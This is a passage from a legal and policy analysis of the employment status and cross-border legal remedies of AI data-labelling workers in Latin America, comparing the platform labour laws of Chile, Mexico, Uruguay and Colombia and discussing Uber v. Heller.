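AI developers usually sign a contract with the platform, not with the worker. The *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), Scale AI's standard contract for business customers, defines a "Remote Worker" as a remote independent contractor who performs "subcontracted labeling services". The customer owns the finished labels. In the agreement, Scale promises to protect the customer's data and keep its secrets, but promises nothing about the labellers' pay or hours. Large developers can negotiate their own contracts, and some may have asked for promises about pay or hours.

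Even if a customer did, the labellers might have no way to hold Scale to them. The standard agreement excludes third-party beneficiaries, so only the companies that signed it can enforce it. Toloka's US arbitration clause, by contrast, lets clients enforce it against a worker with whom they never signed a contract. These contracts come from two different companies, but in each case the company that wrote the contract decided whether outsiders could enforce it.

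The customer terms that Appen (2022) offered to British public bodies are more explicit about who pays. Under these terms, the workers are Appen's contractors, not the customer's employees, and Appen alone is responsible for paying them. A careful buyer would want that clause because, if Appen failed to pay the workers, the buyer could say that it had already paid its supplier.

Payment services add another gap in responsibility, leaving workers with the risk of mistakes by a company that someone else chose. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client's debt for a prepaid task ends when Amazon Payments receives the money, even if Amazon Payments never passes it on. Toloka's duty to pay ends when it transfers the money to an outside payment company, and it accepts no responsibility for what that company does.

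Under these arrangements, clients write the instructions, set the quality standard, own the result and may decide whether the work is good enough, but the worker has no contract through which to hold them to account. The worker can also receive only part of what the client pays. According to Cherry, the outsourcing firm Sama received US$12 for each hour that content moderators in Nairobi worked and paid them between US$1.46 and US$3.74. Sama had to cover offices, managers and other costs from the difference, but the moderators had no say in how it divided the money.

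iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, hired Scale AI to label pictures its machines had taken inside people's homes. Scale passed the work to platform workers in Venezuela, some of whom did not recognise the layout of the rooms and posted pictures in online groups to ask for help. One leaked image showed a person on the toilet. iRobot ended its contract with Scale, as it was entitled to do after a serious breach of privacy. Anyone in Venezuela who lost work as a result had no contract with iRobot and could not complain to it.

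### Borrowed accounts

Some workers don't have a contract with the platform either. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Someone in Europe or North America opens an account, someone in a poorer country does the tasks, and the two split the pay. When the reporters advertised for workers at 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One of them already worked on a Canadian's account for half the pay.

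Pay varies by country, which makes this attractive. One seller advertised a European account at US$35 an hour, and 40% of that would be US$14, more than five times the median the ILO found for web-based work in Latin America. The seller took US$100 from the reporters and delivered nothing, so the advertised rate may be unreliable. The evidence from Latin America is thinner. An unnamed expert told AlgorithmWatch that exchanging accounts has been common in South America, where some people hand one over to pay off a debt.

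Someone working on a borrowed account depends on its owner for pay. If the owner keeps the money, complaining to the platform would reveal a breach of its rules, and the platform would probably close the account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. These measures protect clients, who need to know who sees their data, but they don't help the worker recover the pay.

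### The case that platforms are only go-betweens

Platforms reply that none of this makes them employers. Amazon calls Mechanical Turk a "venue" and says it does not control the tasks or the payment offered and is not a party to deals between workers and clients. Figure Eight (formerly Crowdflower, later bought by Appen) described itself to workers as a place where people could choose tasks that others had posted.

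The argument has some force. Toloka's workers may refuse any task, work for its competitors and stay away for months, and the company promises to use time-tracking software only for billing and detecting fraud. Prassl and Risak, in *Uber, TaskRabbit, & Co* (2016), want to extend employment protection to many platform workers, but they accept that this work can fit around childcare, that it reaches people whose disabilities exclude them from ordinary jobs, and that some people build successful small businesses on it. Tubaro and colleagues also found that many data workers in Argentina and Brazil use the platforms only occasionally. It would be odd to give each of them a full employment contract with every client.

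The weakness of the argument is that a company can control work without a foreman or fixed hours. Prassl and Risak explain that platforms keep the crowd large enough for somebody always to be available, and competition holds prices down. Ratings then replace supervision, because a worker with a poor score gets fewer or worse tasks. In 2010 Crowdflower's chief executive described the attraction as being able to find workers online, "pay them the tiny amount of money, and then get rid of them".

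In 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a man who photographed shop displays for a platform was an employee, although he was free to refuse every task. As Cherry explains, completed tasks earned him points that unlocked better pay, and the court found that the platform had organised the work so that it controlled the place, time and content. His tasks had to be done at particular shops, often within two hours, so the ruling does not automatically apply to someone who labels images at home whenever they like.

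A contract may also describe the work inaccurately. Toloka's workers declare that their trade is separate from Toloka's business and that they control how they work, and they are barred from stating or implying that Toloka directs them. The wording closely matches California's test for employment status. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by the law firm King & Siegel, explains that under this test the hiring company must prove that the worker is free of its control, works outside its usual business and runs an independent business. The declarations therefore seem to have been drafted with Californian courts in mind, even when the worker is a student in Medellín. In a lawsuit against Scale AI, workers alleged that the company took screenshots of their computers, docked their pay when tasks overran its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects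 without notice. If such allegations are true, a contract clause calling workers independent should carry little weight.

### Asking who acts as the employer

Arguments about employment status tend to stall because platform workers have some features of employees and some of freelancers. Prassl and Risak propose asking instead who acts as the employer. Their functional concept of the employer divides the role into five functions, and whoever exercises a function takes on the legal duties that go with it, whatever the contract calls them. A company that exercises all five is the sole employer, while companies that share the functions also share the duties.

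The pedestrian-labelling job from the previous section, which involves a Californian developer, a US platform, a subcontractor and a worker in Recife, shows how this might work. The duties in the last column are examples, because each country's labour code divides them differently.

| Employer function | Who exercises it | Duty that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and ending the relationship | The subcontractor recruits; the platform opens and closes accounts | Fair reasons and notice before closing an account |
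| Receiving the work and its results | The developer owns the outlines | Payment for work that it keeps |
| Providing work and pay | The developer sets the budget; the platform sets the rate and pays | A minimum wage |
| Managing the work | The developer writes the instructions; the platform and subcontractor supervise | Limits on hours and protection from harmful material |
| Running a business in the market, for profit or loss | The platform sells labelling; the developer sells the software | The cost of a cancelled project |

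This answers part of the platforms' case. A translator who sets her own prices, finds her own clients and keeps the profit exercises most of these functions herself and would remain self-employed, while the worker in Recife exercises almost none of them. The approach also covers the developer, which a dispute about whether the platform is the employer would leave out.

A rule that assigns responsibility according to who wrote the instructions and who set the rate would be harder to use than one that names a single employer. The worker would have to show both, though the platform may not tell her who the client is. Three companies could each blame the other two over a claim for US$60. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by making the developer and the platform each liable for the whole sum and letting them divide it afterwards, although a developer might then stop buying from countries with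 such a rule. The ILO also had to decide what duties intermediaries should bear when it wrote its 2026 convention.

Prassl and Risak developed the idea from English and European law. They expressly set aside cases in which the platform, the client and the worker are in different countries, which is the normal situation for the worker in Recife. A Brazilian judge who adopted their approach could trace the instructions to California and hold the developer responsible for part of the worker's wages, but would still need a legal basis for hearing a claim against the developer.

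## What Latin American platform laws cover and leave out

The worker in Recife would depend less on an inventive judge if Brazil had a statute for people who work through platforms. Four Latin American countries have passed one since 2022: Chile, Mexico, Uruguay and Colombia. In *Rights and regulation of platform work in Latin America*, written for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, Meira and Mantilla-León (2026) compared the four statutes and found that all focus on location-based platforms, where the worker has to be in a particular place to deliver a meal or drive a passenger. The wording of the statutes supports this, although Chile's leaves some room for argument.

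Chile's *Ley Núm. 21.431* (Diario Oficial, 2022) added a chapter on platforms to the Labour Code, which took effect on 1 September 2022 (Dirección del Trabajo, 2022). Mexico's Congress added a similar chapter to the Federal Labour Law through a decree, *Se adicionan diversas disposiciones de la Ley Federal del Trabajo* (Diario Oficial, 2024). Uruguay passed a separate statute, Law 20.396 of February 2025 (Presidencia de Uruguay). Colombia included seven articles on delivery platforms in a general labour reform, Law 2466 of June 2025 (Función Pública).

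| | Chile | Mexico | Uruguay | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | September 2022 | June 2025 | May 2025 | 12 months after the government issues regulations |
| Work covered | Services "in a specific geographic territory", such as delivery and passenger transport, "or others" | Paid work that requires the worker's physical presence | Delivery and paid urban passenger transport within Uruguay | Delivery |
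| What counts as a platform | An organisation that runs a paid system through which workers serve users, but not a site that only publishes adverts | Any system that assigns tasks to workers for third parties | Software that connects clients with workers for delivery or urban transport | An app run by a delivery platform company |
| Employment status | Employee or self-employed, by the Labour Code's usual test | Employee if monthly net earnings reach Mexico City's minimum wage, otherwise self-employed | Employee or self-employed, depending on the facts | Employee or self-employed, with facts outweighing the contract |
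| Main rights | Hourly pay floor; ban on discrimination by algorithm; 12 hours' daily rest for the self-employed | Weekly pay; human review of account closures; a document explaining the algorithm | Written reasons for automated decisions; accident insurance; collective bargaining | Human review of automated decisions; shared health and pension contributions |
| Foreign companies | Chilean address for legal notices and a local contact point | No local address required | Uruguayan courts can hear workers' claims; branch, representative or registered address | Registration with the labour ministry, with no special rule |
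| Labelling images at home | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### The same labeller in four countries

Mexico's platform rules don't cover a woman who labels street photographs at home for a US platform. Article 291-A covers paid activities that require the worker's "presencia física", or physical presence, and her client doesn't need her to be in any particular place. Without that requirement she would have a good chance of being covered, because the next article defines a platform as any set of systems that assigns tasks to workers for third parties, which describes Scale AI as well as Uber.

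The Mexican wording would also divide data workers by whether their job requires them to be in a particular place. The reform could well cover someone who photographs shop fronts in Guadalajara for an AI company, but it would not cover someone who labels the same photographs at home.

Platform laws in Uruguay and Colombia leave out people who label data at home because they apply only to certain trades. Uruguay's law covers only delivery and paid urban passenger transport, as did the government bill that the Ministerio de Trabajo y Seguridad Social (2022) sent to parliament. Colombia's articles cover only delivery, so they exclude passenger drivers as well as data workers.

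Colombia's reform defines transnational telework as work that someone does from another country under an employment relationship concluded in Colombia, and it applies Colombian law to that contract. An accountant at a Bogotá company who moves to Madrid therefore keeps her Colombian rights. The rule does not help the student in Medellín who labels images for an Amsterdam company, because it covers only workers who already have an employment contract with a Colombian firm.

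Chile's law is harder to interpret. It applies to platforms whose system lets workers perform services for users "en un territorio geográfico específico" (in a specific geographic territory). Its examples are the collection and delivery of goods and small-scale passenger transport, "u otros" (or others). A lawyer for the labeller would begin with "u otros". The lawyer could add that the law includes applications on fixed devices, which couriers hardly need, and that the labeller works on Chilean territory, in her own flat. Self-employed workers may also choose their own working zone if the contract does not name one.

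The platform's lawyer would probably have the better case. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it, and delivery and transport both have to happen where the user needs them. On the labeller's reading, the words "specific geographic territory" would exclude nobody, since everyone works somewhere. Other provisions are also written for work in the streets. For instance, the platform must tell workers where each job will take place and supply cyclists and motorcyclists with helmets, knee pads and elbow pads. Meira and Mantilla-León also conclude that the territorial phrase limits the law to location-based work, but a Chilean court would have to reach that conclusion by interpretation, whereas the other three laws explicitly exclude the labeller.

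### Employee or self-employed

The laws do not make every courier an employee. Chile applies the ordinary test in article 7 of its Labour Code, which depends on whether the person works under subordination. Colombia allows couriers to be either employees or self-employed, and requires the platform to tell them which they are. It also keeps the principle that facts outweigh the words of a contract. Meira and Mantilla-León object that, in practice, platforms can still classify people as self-employed and leave them to sue.

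Uruguayan courts had unanimously treated app drivers and couriers as employees, according to Cuesta Duarte (2022), the research institute of the national trade union federation. Unions feared that the new platform work bill would weaken this position, even though it claimed to leave employment status open. *Reglamentación de la ley sobre trabajo en empresas que utilizan plataformas digitales*, a presentation on the government website gub.uy, later described the law as favouring self-employment.

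Meira and Mantilla-León also criticise the Uruguayan law for leaving employment status largely to the parties. The implementing decree from the Ministerio de Trabajo y Seguridad Social (2025) partly corrects this. Under the decree, status depends on the facts of the work and the pay, whatever the contract calls them. Disputes are assessed using the indicators in the ILO's Recommendation 198, a non-binding text on recognising an employment relationship.

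Mexico classifies platform workers by their monthly earnings. Those who take orders through the app and earn at least Mexico City's monthly minimum wage, after costs, are employees for that month, however few hours they worked. Those who earn less are self-employed. They keep most of the rights in the law's platform work chapter while they are working. The platform must still cover them for accidents at work, but it does not have to pay their regular social security or housing fund contributions.

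This threshold is simple to apply, but few data workers would benefit if Mexico extended the law to them. The Argentine workers whom Tubaro and colleagues surveyed earned, on average, less than half the local minimum wage from data work, so a threshold set in the same way would have classified most of them as self-employed in most months. Mexico does prohibit platforms from manipulating workers' income to keep them below the threshold, a sensible precaution when the platform decides how many tasks each person sees.

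### Rights that data workers miss

Several of these rights would have helped the student in Medellín whose client rejected US$60 of labels. In Uruguay, a platform that uses an automated system to refuse someone's pay must give written reasons within 48 hours and name a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. Once Colombia's articles take effect, they will bar delivery platforms from withholding pay or suspending a worker without justification, and let workers request human review of automated decisions. They will cover food couriers in Medellín, but not the student.

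The student also did not know which AI developer would use her labels. Chilean law requires a platform to identify the user before a worker accepts a job, whether the worker is an employee or self-employed. This information is of modest use to a delivery courier, but for a data worker it would reveal the company at the top of the supply chain, whose identity Outlier's and Toloka's confidentiality rules are designed to keep secret.

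Mexico protects workers against sudden account closures. Human staff with real authority must review decisions that restrict access to the platform, and a closure without a written explanation is void. Workers may also turn down disproportionately low-paid tasks without losing access. But employment ends automatically, without compensation, after 30 consecutive days of inactivity. This would affect many data workers, whose projects stop and start without warning.

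Chile's pay floor would probably cost labelling platforms the most. Self-employed workers must receive, for each hour of service, at least the monthly minimum wage divided by 180, plus 20%. Based on Fairwork's figure for Chile's ordinary minimum wage, the floor is about US$3.80 an hour, compared with the ILO's regional median of US$2.57 for web-based work. Platforms would have to raise many rates or stop sending some tasks to Chile.

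The laws differ in how they count unpaid waiting. Mexico counts working time only from when a worker accepts a task until they complete it. Chile and Uruguay count the whole period from login to logout for employees, although Uruguay deducts certain pauses. Self-employed workers do not get the same treatment. Chile's pay floor for them covers only hours of actual service, and the extra 20% is the only allowance for anything else. Meira and Mantilla-León write that none of the four laws clearly recognises waiting as working time, which is too harsh on Chile and Uruguay given their rules for employees.

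Meira and Mantilla-León's criticism of the rules on algorithms is stronger. The laws give workers more information about how software assigns tasks and ratings, but none provides for independent audits to check whether this information is true. Chile does let the authorities inspect a platform's code and the data behind its decisions, but it does not give unions the same access.

Even a broader scope clause might not cover the AI developer. Under Mexico's chapter, those who benefit from platform tasks are neither employers nor jointly liable for the workers. That rule is reasonable for a family ordering dinner, but if lawmakers extended the chapter to data work without changing the rule, the chapter would also exempt a Californian company that ordered 50,000 labelled photographs, wrote the instructions and set the deadline. Under Prassl and Risak's functional approach, the developer would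 have some obligations to the workers.

### The strongest cross-border rules apply to couriers and drivers

Uruguay went furthest in dealing with foreign companies. Its law applies to platforms wherever they are established, as long as the delivery or journey takes place in Uruguay. Contracts may not prevent workers from seeking redress, and Uruguayan courts can hear any contract dispute that a worker resident in the country brings against a platform. Under the decree, the company must also have a branch or permanent representative in Uruguay or, failing that, a registered address with the state insurance bank. It must keep accident records in a database located in Uruguay.

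Chile requires a contract with a self-employed worker to name a Chilean address for official notices. All platforms must have a complaints channel with a physical office, a local telephone number and a responsible representative. The Chilean statute gives a three-year grace period only to companies that did not yet meet article 19 of the Labour Code, which requires most of an employer's workers to be Chilean nationals. Foreign platforms therefore had no general grace period for the rights in the new chapter. The statute's text does not support Meira and Mantilla-León's report that companies with fewer than 15% of their staff in Chile had three years to comply with the law.

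Mexico's chapter requires platforms to give the labour authorities any information they request, but it does not require platforms to have a Mexican address. Colombian delivery platforms must register with the labour ministry and report their number of active workers every quarter.

These provisions were easier to write for couriers and drivers than they would be for data workers. A delivery company already has reasons to keep an address in Montevideo because it needs restaurants, customers and usually a sales team there, while the student's platform needs only her laptop. Uruguay's law gives couriers access to a local court, but the student would gain more from such a rule because without it she has to sue in Amsterdam.

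Uruguay's law matters for the rest of the region because a small state considered itself free to regulate companies established abroad when the work was done at home. The same legal basis would cover image labelling in a flat in Montevideo. Collecting money from a company with no assets in the country is a separate problem, but the narrow scope of the region's platform laws did not come from a lack of power to write broader ones.

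### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil has no dedicated platform law, although Meira and Mantilla-León count nearly 35 bills in its Congress between 2020 and January 2026. The federal government negotiated its own bill, PLP 12/2024, with companies and workers' representatives. The bill offered drivers minimum earnings, collective bargaining and employer social security contributions. It left out delivery workers because the negotiators could not agree on whether couriers were subordinate to the platforms.

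Brazil's Bill 5547/2025 would create a national statute for "App-Based and Digital Economy Workers", with rules on algorithms, personal data, safety at work and social protection. Meira and Mantilla-León contrast it with the usual Brazilian practice of regulating transport and delivery separately. A statute for the whole digital economy could include people who label images or rate chatbot answers, depending on its final definitions. Brazil's domestic click farms would be an obvious place to apply it.

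The question has also reached Brazil's Supreme Court. In October 2025 the court heard arguments in an appeal by Uber against a ruling that a driver was its employee, alongside a similar dispute involving the delivery company Rappi. Its decision in the Uber appeal will bind lower courts in similar cases. Because both disputes concern people who work on the road, a ruling would not decide whether someone who labels data at home is an employee, but the judges' view of control through ratings and algorithms could influence how labour courts treat home labellers.

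Argentina had nearly 28 bills between 2019 and January 2026. They differed on the main question of how to classify platform workers. A 2023 Senate bill proposed a separate category for them, while a 2024 lower-house bill placed them under the ordinary Employment Contract Law. According to Meira and Mantilla-León, both lapsed because of business opposition and a lack of political agreement. An earlier government draft, *Estatuto del Trabajador de Plataformas Digitales Bajo Demanda* (2020), would have covered only people who travel to deliver goods.

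In December 2025, Argentina's government introduced a labour reform bill with a special regime for passenger transport and delivery through apps. It classifies these workers as independent, and organisations of platform workers rejected it. Data workers fall outside this regime too, but here exclusion may work in their favour, because a home labeller can still argue under the general law that the facts make her an employee.

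Meira and Mantilla-León argue that, across the region, special categories for platform workers have tended to consolidate separate, weaker regimes and limit the growth of case law that had often favoured workers. Simply adding data work to a law that creates such a category would give data workers some rights, but it could make it harder for them to prove they are employees.

### What the general labour code still offers

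The general labour code still protects workers whom platform laws exclude, if they can prove employment. Rodríguez Yaben (2021) found that courts in Uruguayan platform cases may use several standards, but that legal subordination remains the central one. The worker must show that she takes orders from the company in practice, even if the contract classifies her as a business.

Recommendation 198 lists indicators of an employment relationship, including working under another party's control, doing the work personally, following set hours, using the other party's tools, receiving regular pay and depending on that pay for most of one's income. A worker need not meet all of them, and courts weigh the evidence together.

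The student in Medellín would have mixed evidence that she is an employee. She follows detailed instructions and does the labelling herself, and the platform can close her account. But she uses her own computer, chooses her hours and may work for a competitor the same afternoon. A judge who thinks of an employee as someone with a shift and a supervisor may well decide against her. Her chances would improve if she worked for one platform all week, attended compulsory training and had software recording her screen.

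The workers in Tubaro and colleagues' surveys would differ just as much, because most of the Venezuelans lived mainly on data work and most of the Argentines and Brazilians did not. For someone who labels images for an hour after work, a minimum fee and a fast way to challenge rejected tasks may be worth more than an uncertain claim to paid holidays.

Court decisions on couriers and drivers offer data workers limited help. Meira and Mantilla-León cite rulings in favour of delivery or ride-hailing workers from courts in Argentina, Uruguay, Chile and Brazil. A data worker could use the courts' reasoning on ratings, pay and control. But couriers and drivers could also point to zones, routes and waiting times, and their platforms operated in the country where they sued.

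Evidence is another weakness of the general route. Chile requires platforms to keep a reliable record of their employees' hours, and Mexico requires weekly receipts showing the number of tasks and the time worked. Workers outside these laws may have to reconstruct their hours from payment messages and screenshots, and their platform may not allow them to keep these. An employee of a local outsourcing firm can prove their hours much more easily because the contract and payroll are in the country.

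A worker who proves employment must also persuade a court to hear a case against a foreign company, despite contract terms that send disputes to another country's courts.

### Why lawmakers began with riders and drivers

Couriers were highly visible in 2020, when they delivered food and medicine in cities under lockdown. In April they coordinated protests across several Latin American countries, and more protests followed in July, in ten Brazilian cities and in countries including Colombia, Chile and Mexico. Workers logged off together, refused orders and kept the platforms from serving customers, who could notice the disruption. In May 2020, a month after the first protests, four Chilean senators introduced the bill that became the country's platform law.

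Unions turned these grievances into proposals. Workers for Cornershop, a Chilean grocery app, formed a union in 2017, and couriers in Argentina and Uruguay organised the following year. Colombian and Mexican workers later created their own organisations. In Colombia, two unions negotiated informally with the government and an industry association before the reform. Mexico's bill also came out of talks with platforms and workers, according to the record of the Cámara de Diputados. Delivery workers and drivers are listed there as examples of the people the bill should protect.

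Having companies to negotiate with also helped. Rappi began in Colombia and grew into one of the region's largest delivery platforms, so the government could call in local managers and expect them to return. Earlier laws abroad provided models, including Spain's 2021 "Rider Law", which presumed that platform delivery workers were employees.

Data workers have few of these advantages. They do not meet outside restaurants, and a labeller in Córdoba may never speak to another worker in the same city. If they went on strike, a developer in California might notice a missed deadline, but nobody in Córdoba would. Confidentiality rules make organising harder, and some workers do not know which company to organise against.

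*Regulación del trabajo de plataformas digitales*, a presentation for RIAL, a network of labour ministries in the Americas, says that early attempts to regulate platform work concentrated on location-based workers, such as riders, although they were the smaller group. It puts platform work at 3% of employment in Chile and location-based work at 1%. The other two percentage points include people who sell goods online, so they do not all represent data workers. Location-based workers seem to have attracted attention because of their visibility as much as their numbers.

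Crane and colleagues' idea that governments sometimes choose to leave a governance gap fits this history, though Meira and Mantilla-León do not show that any parliament considered data workers and decided against protecting them. They explain how riders won a place in the laws. Lawmakers may not have thought about data workers, who never approached them. The omission at least needs an explanation in Mexico, where the words "physical presence" exclude everyone who labels data at home.

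Bills elsewhere have similar limits. Proposals in Costa Rica and Paraguay focus on delivery and private transport. A Panamanian bill would create a register of delivery workers, and the Dominican Republic's proposal deals with transport.

### The risk of losing foreign work

The most serious argument against extending these laws is that poor workers might lose access to foreign income. A food delivery company in Santiago needs couriers there, but a company that buys image labels can get them from Nairobi or Manila, and it can remove a country from its sign-up page in minutes. Some platforms already exclude or limit workers from certain countries. If Chile applied its pay floor to labelling, some clients would probably pay it and others would leave.

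Platforms made a version of this argument in Mexico, presenting labour rights as incompatible with flexible work. Meira and Mantilla-León call the platforms' campaigns disinformation and say they created resistance among workers. The researchers were writing for an advocacy organisation, though, and workers can have sound reasons to worry about losing flexible hours. The argument did not stop the reform, which the Cámara de Diputados (2024) approved in general with 462 votes in favour. The final text lets workers log in and out when they like.

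The risk of losing clients varies with the rule, though. A pay floor raises the price of every task, and clients can compare that price across countries. Giving written reasons for a rejected batch costs much less, particularly since a platform's reviewers must already have decided why they rejected it. Paying for work that the client keeps also costs much less. Lawmakers worried about losing clients could begin with these two protections for home-based workers and leave minimum pay until they know more about the market.

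Some data work is harder to move abroad than labelling street photographs. A developer who wants a chatbot to understand Brazilian legal language or Chilean slang cannot replace every worker with someone on another continent. But Spanish firms that buy data in the region for its language can choose between Spanish-speaking countries, so a pay floor in Chile could send work to Colombia. Governments could reduce the incentive to move work by adopting similar rules together.

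None of the four laws clearly covers web-based work, so nobody can say how much work a country would lose by regulating it. The threat that work will move elsewhere is more credible for labelling than for food delivery. A government could test that threat with an inexpensive rule before deciding on an expensive one.

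## Which court can hear a claim and whose law applies

Suppose the student in Medellín ignores the clause that sends her US$60 dispute to Amsterdam and sues Toloka in Colombia. Before considering the rejected labels, the judge must decide whether a Colombian court has jurisdiction over a Dutch company, whether the clause binds her, and which country's law governs the contract. Each country decides these questions under its own private international law, which is mostly domestic law despite its name, so judges in São Paulo and Montevideo can treat the same contract differently.

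Latin American labour codes give generous protection to employees who work in the country, wherever they signed the contract. The codes are poorly suited to people who work from home for a company with no local office, under a contract that classifies them as self-employed.

### Jurisdiction over a company with no local office

Courts normally accept claims against a defendant based in their own country. Labour codes usually also allow claims at the place of work, since few employees could afford to sue at a distant head office. Under Article 651 of Brazil's labour code, the CLT, the labour court where the employee works hears the case, even if the employer hired them elsewhere or abroad. Article 423 of Chile's Labour Code lets the worker choose between the defendant's home court and the court at the place of work, and Colombian labour procedure has long offered a similar choice.

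Legislators wrote these rules mainly to divide cases among domestic courts, but the rules also support jurisdiction over foreign employers. Brazil's Civil Procedure Code adds a broader ground, allowing Brazilian courts to hear a case if the defendant had to perform the obligation in Brazil or if the claim arises from something that happened there. The worker in Recife who outlines pedestrians for a Californian developer could rely on either code if the judge accepts that she works in Recife.

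Uruguay has more modern rules in Law 19.920, its general statute on private international law, published by Presidencia de Uruguay in November 2020. As Ferreira Marino explained in a 2022 article, the country had previously relied on two grounds of jurisdiction. The new law lists many, including a special ground for employment contracts in article 59. A worker domiciled in Uruguay can sue there, whether or not the employer has an office in the country. An employee in Montevideo who works remotely for a Californian company can therefore sue in her local court.

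A self-employed labeller must rely on one of the general grounds in article 57. A Uruguayan court can hear her claim if the company is domiciled in Uruguay, if it made the contract through a branch or agent there, if Uruguayan law governs the dispute, or if the company defends the case without objecting to jurisdiction. An open labelling platform is unlikely to have a branch in Uruguay, its contract probably names another law, and its lawyers will know to object to jurisdiction.

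As a last resort, Article 57 also provides what lawyers call a forum of necessity, under which a Uruguayan court may hear a case that would otherwise fall outside its jurisdiction if five conditions are all met. The court must need to take the case to avoid a denial of justice, and a trial abroad must be impossible or unreasonable to demand. The case must have relevant links with Uruguay, and the court must be able to guarantee due process and issue a judgment that can be enforced.

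Someone in the student's position could make a good argument about the cost of suing abroad, because it is unreasonable to spend thousands of dollars to recover US$60. Enforcement is harder to argue. If the platform has no money in Uruguay, the worker has to persuade the judge that a foreign court would enforce the judgment. The rule is meant for people who have nowhere else to sue, but it may fail them when the company's assets are all abroad.

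### Where online work takes place

Rules based on the place of work require a single location, which is clear when a courier delivers a meal in a particular street. The location is harder to settle for the worker in Recife, who draws her outlines on a laptop at home, because the photographs may be on a server in Virginia, the platform's managers in San Francisco and the developer's engineers in another city.

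A Brazilian data worker's home is the best candidate for her place of work. She does the work there and pays local prices for food and electricity, and if the work makes her ill, the Brazilian health system treats her. The server's location is a poor substitute because the company chooses it and can change it overnight without telling her. The client's country is a better candidate than the server's, since the finished labels are used there, but her place of work would then change whenever the client did. She might outline pedestrians for a Californian firm in the morning and transcribe speech for a Russian one in the afternoon. Workers who have never been told who the client is would not know which country that was.

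Platforms already sort workers by country, which weakens the objection that applying the law of each worker's country would expose them to dozens of labour laws on a single project. A platform that limits Venezuelans to 10% of its tasks, or advertises different rates in different countries, knows where it is buying labour and can find out what the law there requires.

The objection is stronger when workers conceal their location. If someone in Kenya uses a Canadian's account, the platform may believe the worker is in Canada. A court could still find that Kenya was the place of work, because the person worked there. It would be harder to blame the platform for breaking detailed Kenyan rules on hours or record-keeping, though it could still owe payment for the work it kept.

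Platforms could find some support in article 48 of Uruguay's statute. When a contract for services names no law and the service relates to a particular place, the law of the place where the service takes effect applies. A platform could argue that labels take effect where the developer trains its model. The worker could reply that a labelled photograph, unlike an engineer's report on a particular bridge, is equally useful in any data centre. If she is right, Uruguayan law applies under the article because Uruguay is the home of the person who performs the service.

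### Contracts that name another court or an arbitrator

Even a court with jurisdiction may have to decline a case if the contract sends disputes to a foreign court or an arbitrator. Arbitration clauses have stronger international backing than foreign court clauses. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member states must generally send the parties to arbitration unless the agreement is void or cannot be carried out.

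Chile's Labour Code does not let the parties change the territorial jurisdiction of its labour courts by agreement. In Brazil, guidance issued by the Superior Labour Court in 2016 excludes the civil rules on contractual choice of court from labour cases. Since 2017, the CLT has allowed arbitration clauses in individual employment contracts only for people who earn more than twice the maximum social security benefit, and only if the employee proposes the clause or expressly agrees to it. Brazilian data workers averaged US$112 a month in the survey by Tubaro and colleagues, far below that threshold.

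Article 60 of Uruguay's statute accepts a written choice of court in an ordinary contract unless one party obtained it in a "clearly abusive" way. It prohibits such agreements for the contracts listed in article 50, which include individual employment contracts, except those for remote work. A platform could therefore argue that it may name a foreign court in a remote employee's contract. The employee could answer that article 59 lets every worker domiciled in Uruguay bring a claim in its courts, with no exception for remote work. The employee's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the text permits both.

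A self-employed labeller would have to show that the clause is abusive. She accepted it with a click and could not negotiate it, but millions of ordinary contracts are made the same way. Canada's Supreme Court has explained when such a clause is abusive.

### Uber v. Heller

David Heller, who delivered food through UberEATS in Ontario, started a class action in 2017 on behalf of drivers in the province. He claimed that they were employees and that Uber had denied them benefits required by Ontario law. According to York University's *No “Rule of Uber”* (2020), the proposed claim was worth $400 million.

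Uber asked the Ontario courts to halt the case because every driver had accepted a clause requiring mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost US$14,500 in administrative and filing fees, according to Conflict of Laws' *Uber Arbitration Clause Unconscionable*. *Supreme Court of Canada Deals Blow to Uber, Declares Arbitration Clauses Invalid* (Hunter, 2020) explains that the contract also applied Dutch law and the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The average Venezuelan in Tubaro and colleagues' survey would need more than 17 years of data-work earnings to pay such a fee.

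Uber's best argument was that an arbitrator, rather than a court, should decide whether Heller had to arbitrate. Under a widely accepted principle called competence-competence, arbitrators normally rule first on their own jurisdiction, so that a party can't escape an arbitration agreement just by challenging it in court. Applied strictly, the principle would have required Heller to pay US$14,500 to have an arbitrator in the Netherlands decide whether the agreement bound him.

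In June 2020 the Supreme Court rejected Uber's appeal by eight votes to one. Global Arbitration News notes that it kept the general principle but created an exception, which lets a court decide the matter itself if sending it to an arbitrator would probably mean that nobody ever decides it. The majority held that the clause was invalid under the doctrine of unconscionability, which protects a weaker party from a very bad bargain. In a passage quoted by the law firm Siskinds, the majority reasoned that a worker who has no practical hope of reaching an arbitrator has no way to settle the dispute.

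The majority did not decide whether Heller was an employee. It also did not decide whether the clause unlawfully excluded Ontario's employment standards, according to Raymer (2020), in *Uber's arbitration clause in contract with Ontario drivers is unconscionable, SCC rules*. The ruling let the class action go on to the next stage, at which a court decides whether to certify it. The dissenting judge, Suzanne Côté, would have sent the dispute to arbitration on condition that Uber advanced the fees.

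Côté's solution shows how a platform can write an arbitration clause that survives the majority's reasoning, by paying the arbitrator or holding the hearing by video. The student in Medellín can use an ordinary court but faces the cost of a Dutch lawyer instead, which is harder to state as a single figure at the start of a claim.

Heller is not binding in Latin America, and most legal systems there have no doctrine of unconscionability in the Canadian form. A Uruguayan judge could still use its reasoning to interpret "clearly abusive". The fit is imperfect, because article 60 covers how a party obtained the agreement, while the Canadian judges also looked at how harsh its terms were. The argument may be easier to make under the forum of necessity, where the judge must consider whether it's reasonable to send the worker abroad. The worker in Heller also delivered food in Ontario, so the court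 never had to decide where online work takes place.

### Choosing the law that governs the contract

A worker who wins the right to sue at home may still have her claim decided under another country's law, because judges regularly apply foreign law. Under article 46 of Uruguay's statute, choosing a country's law does not amount to choosing its courts, or the other way round.

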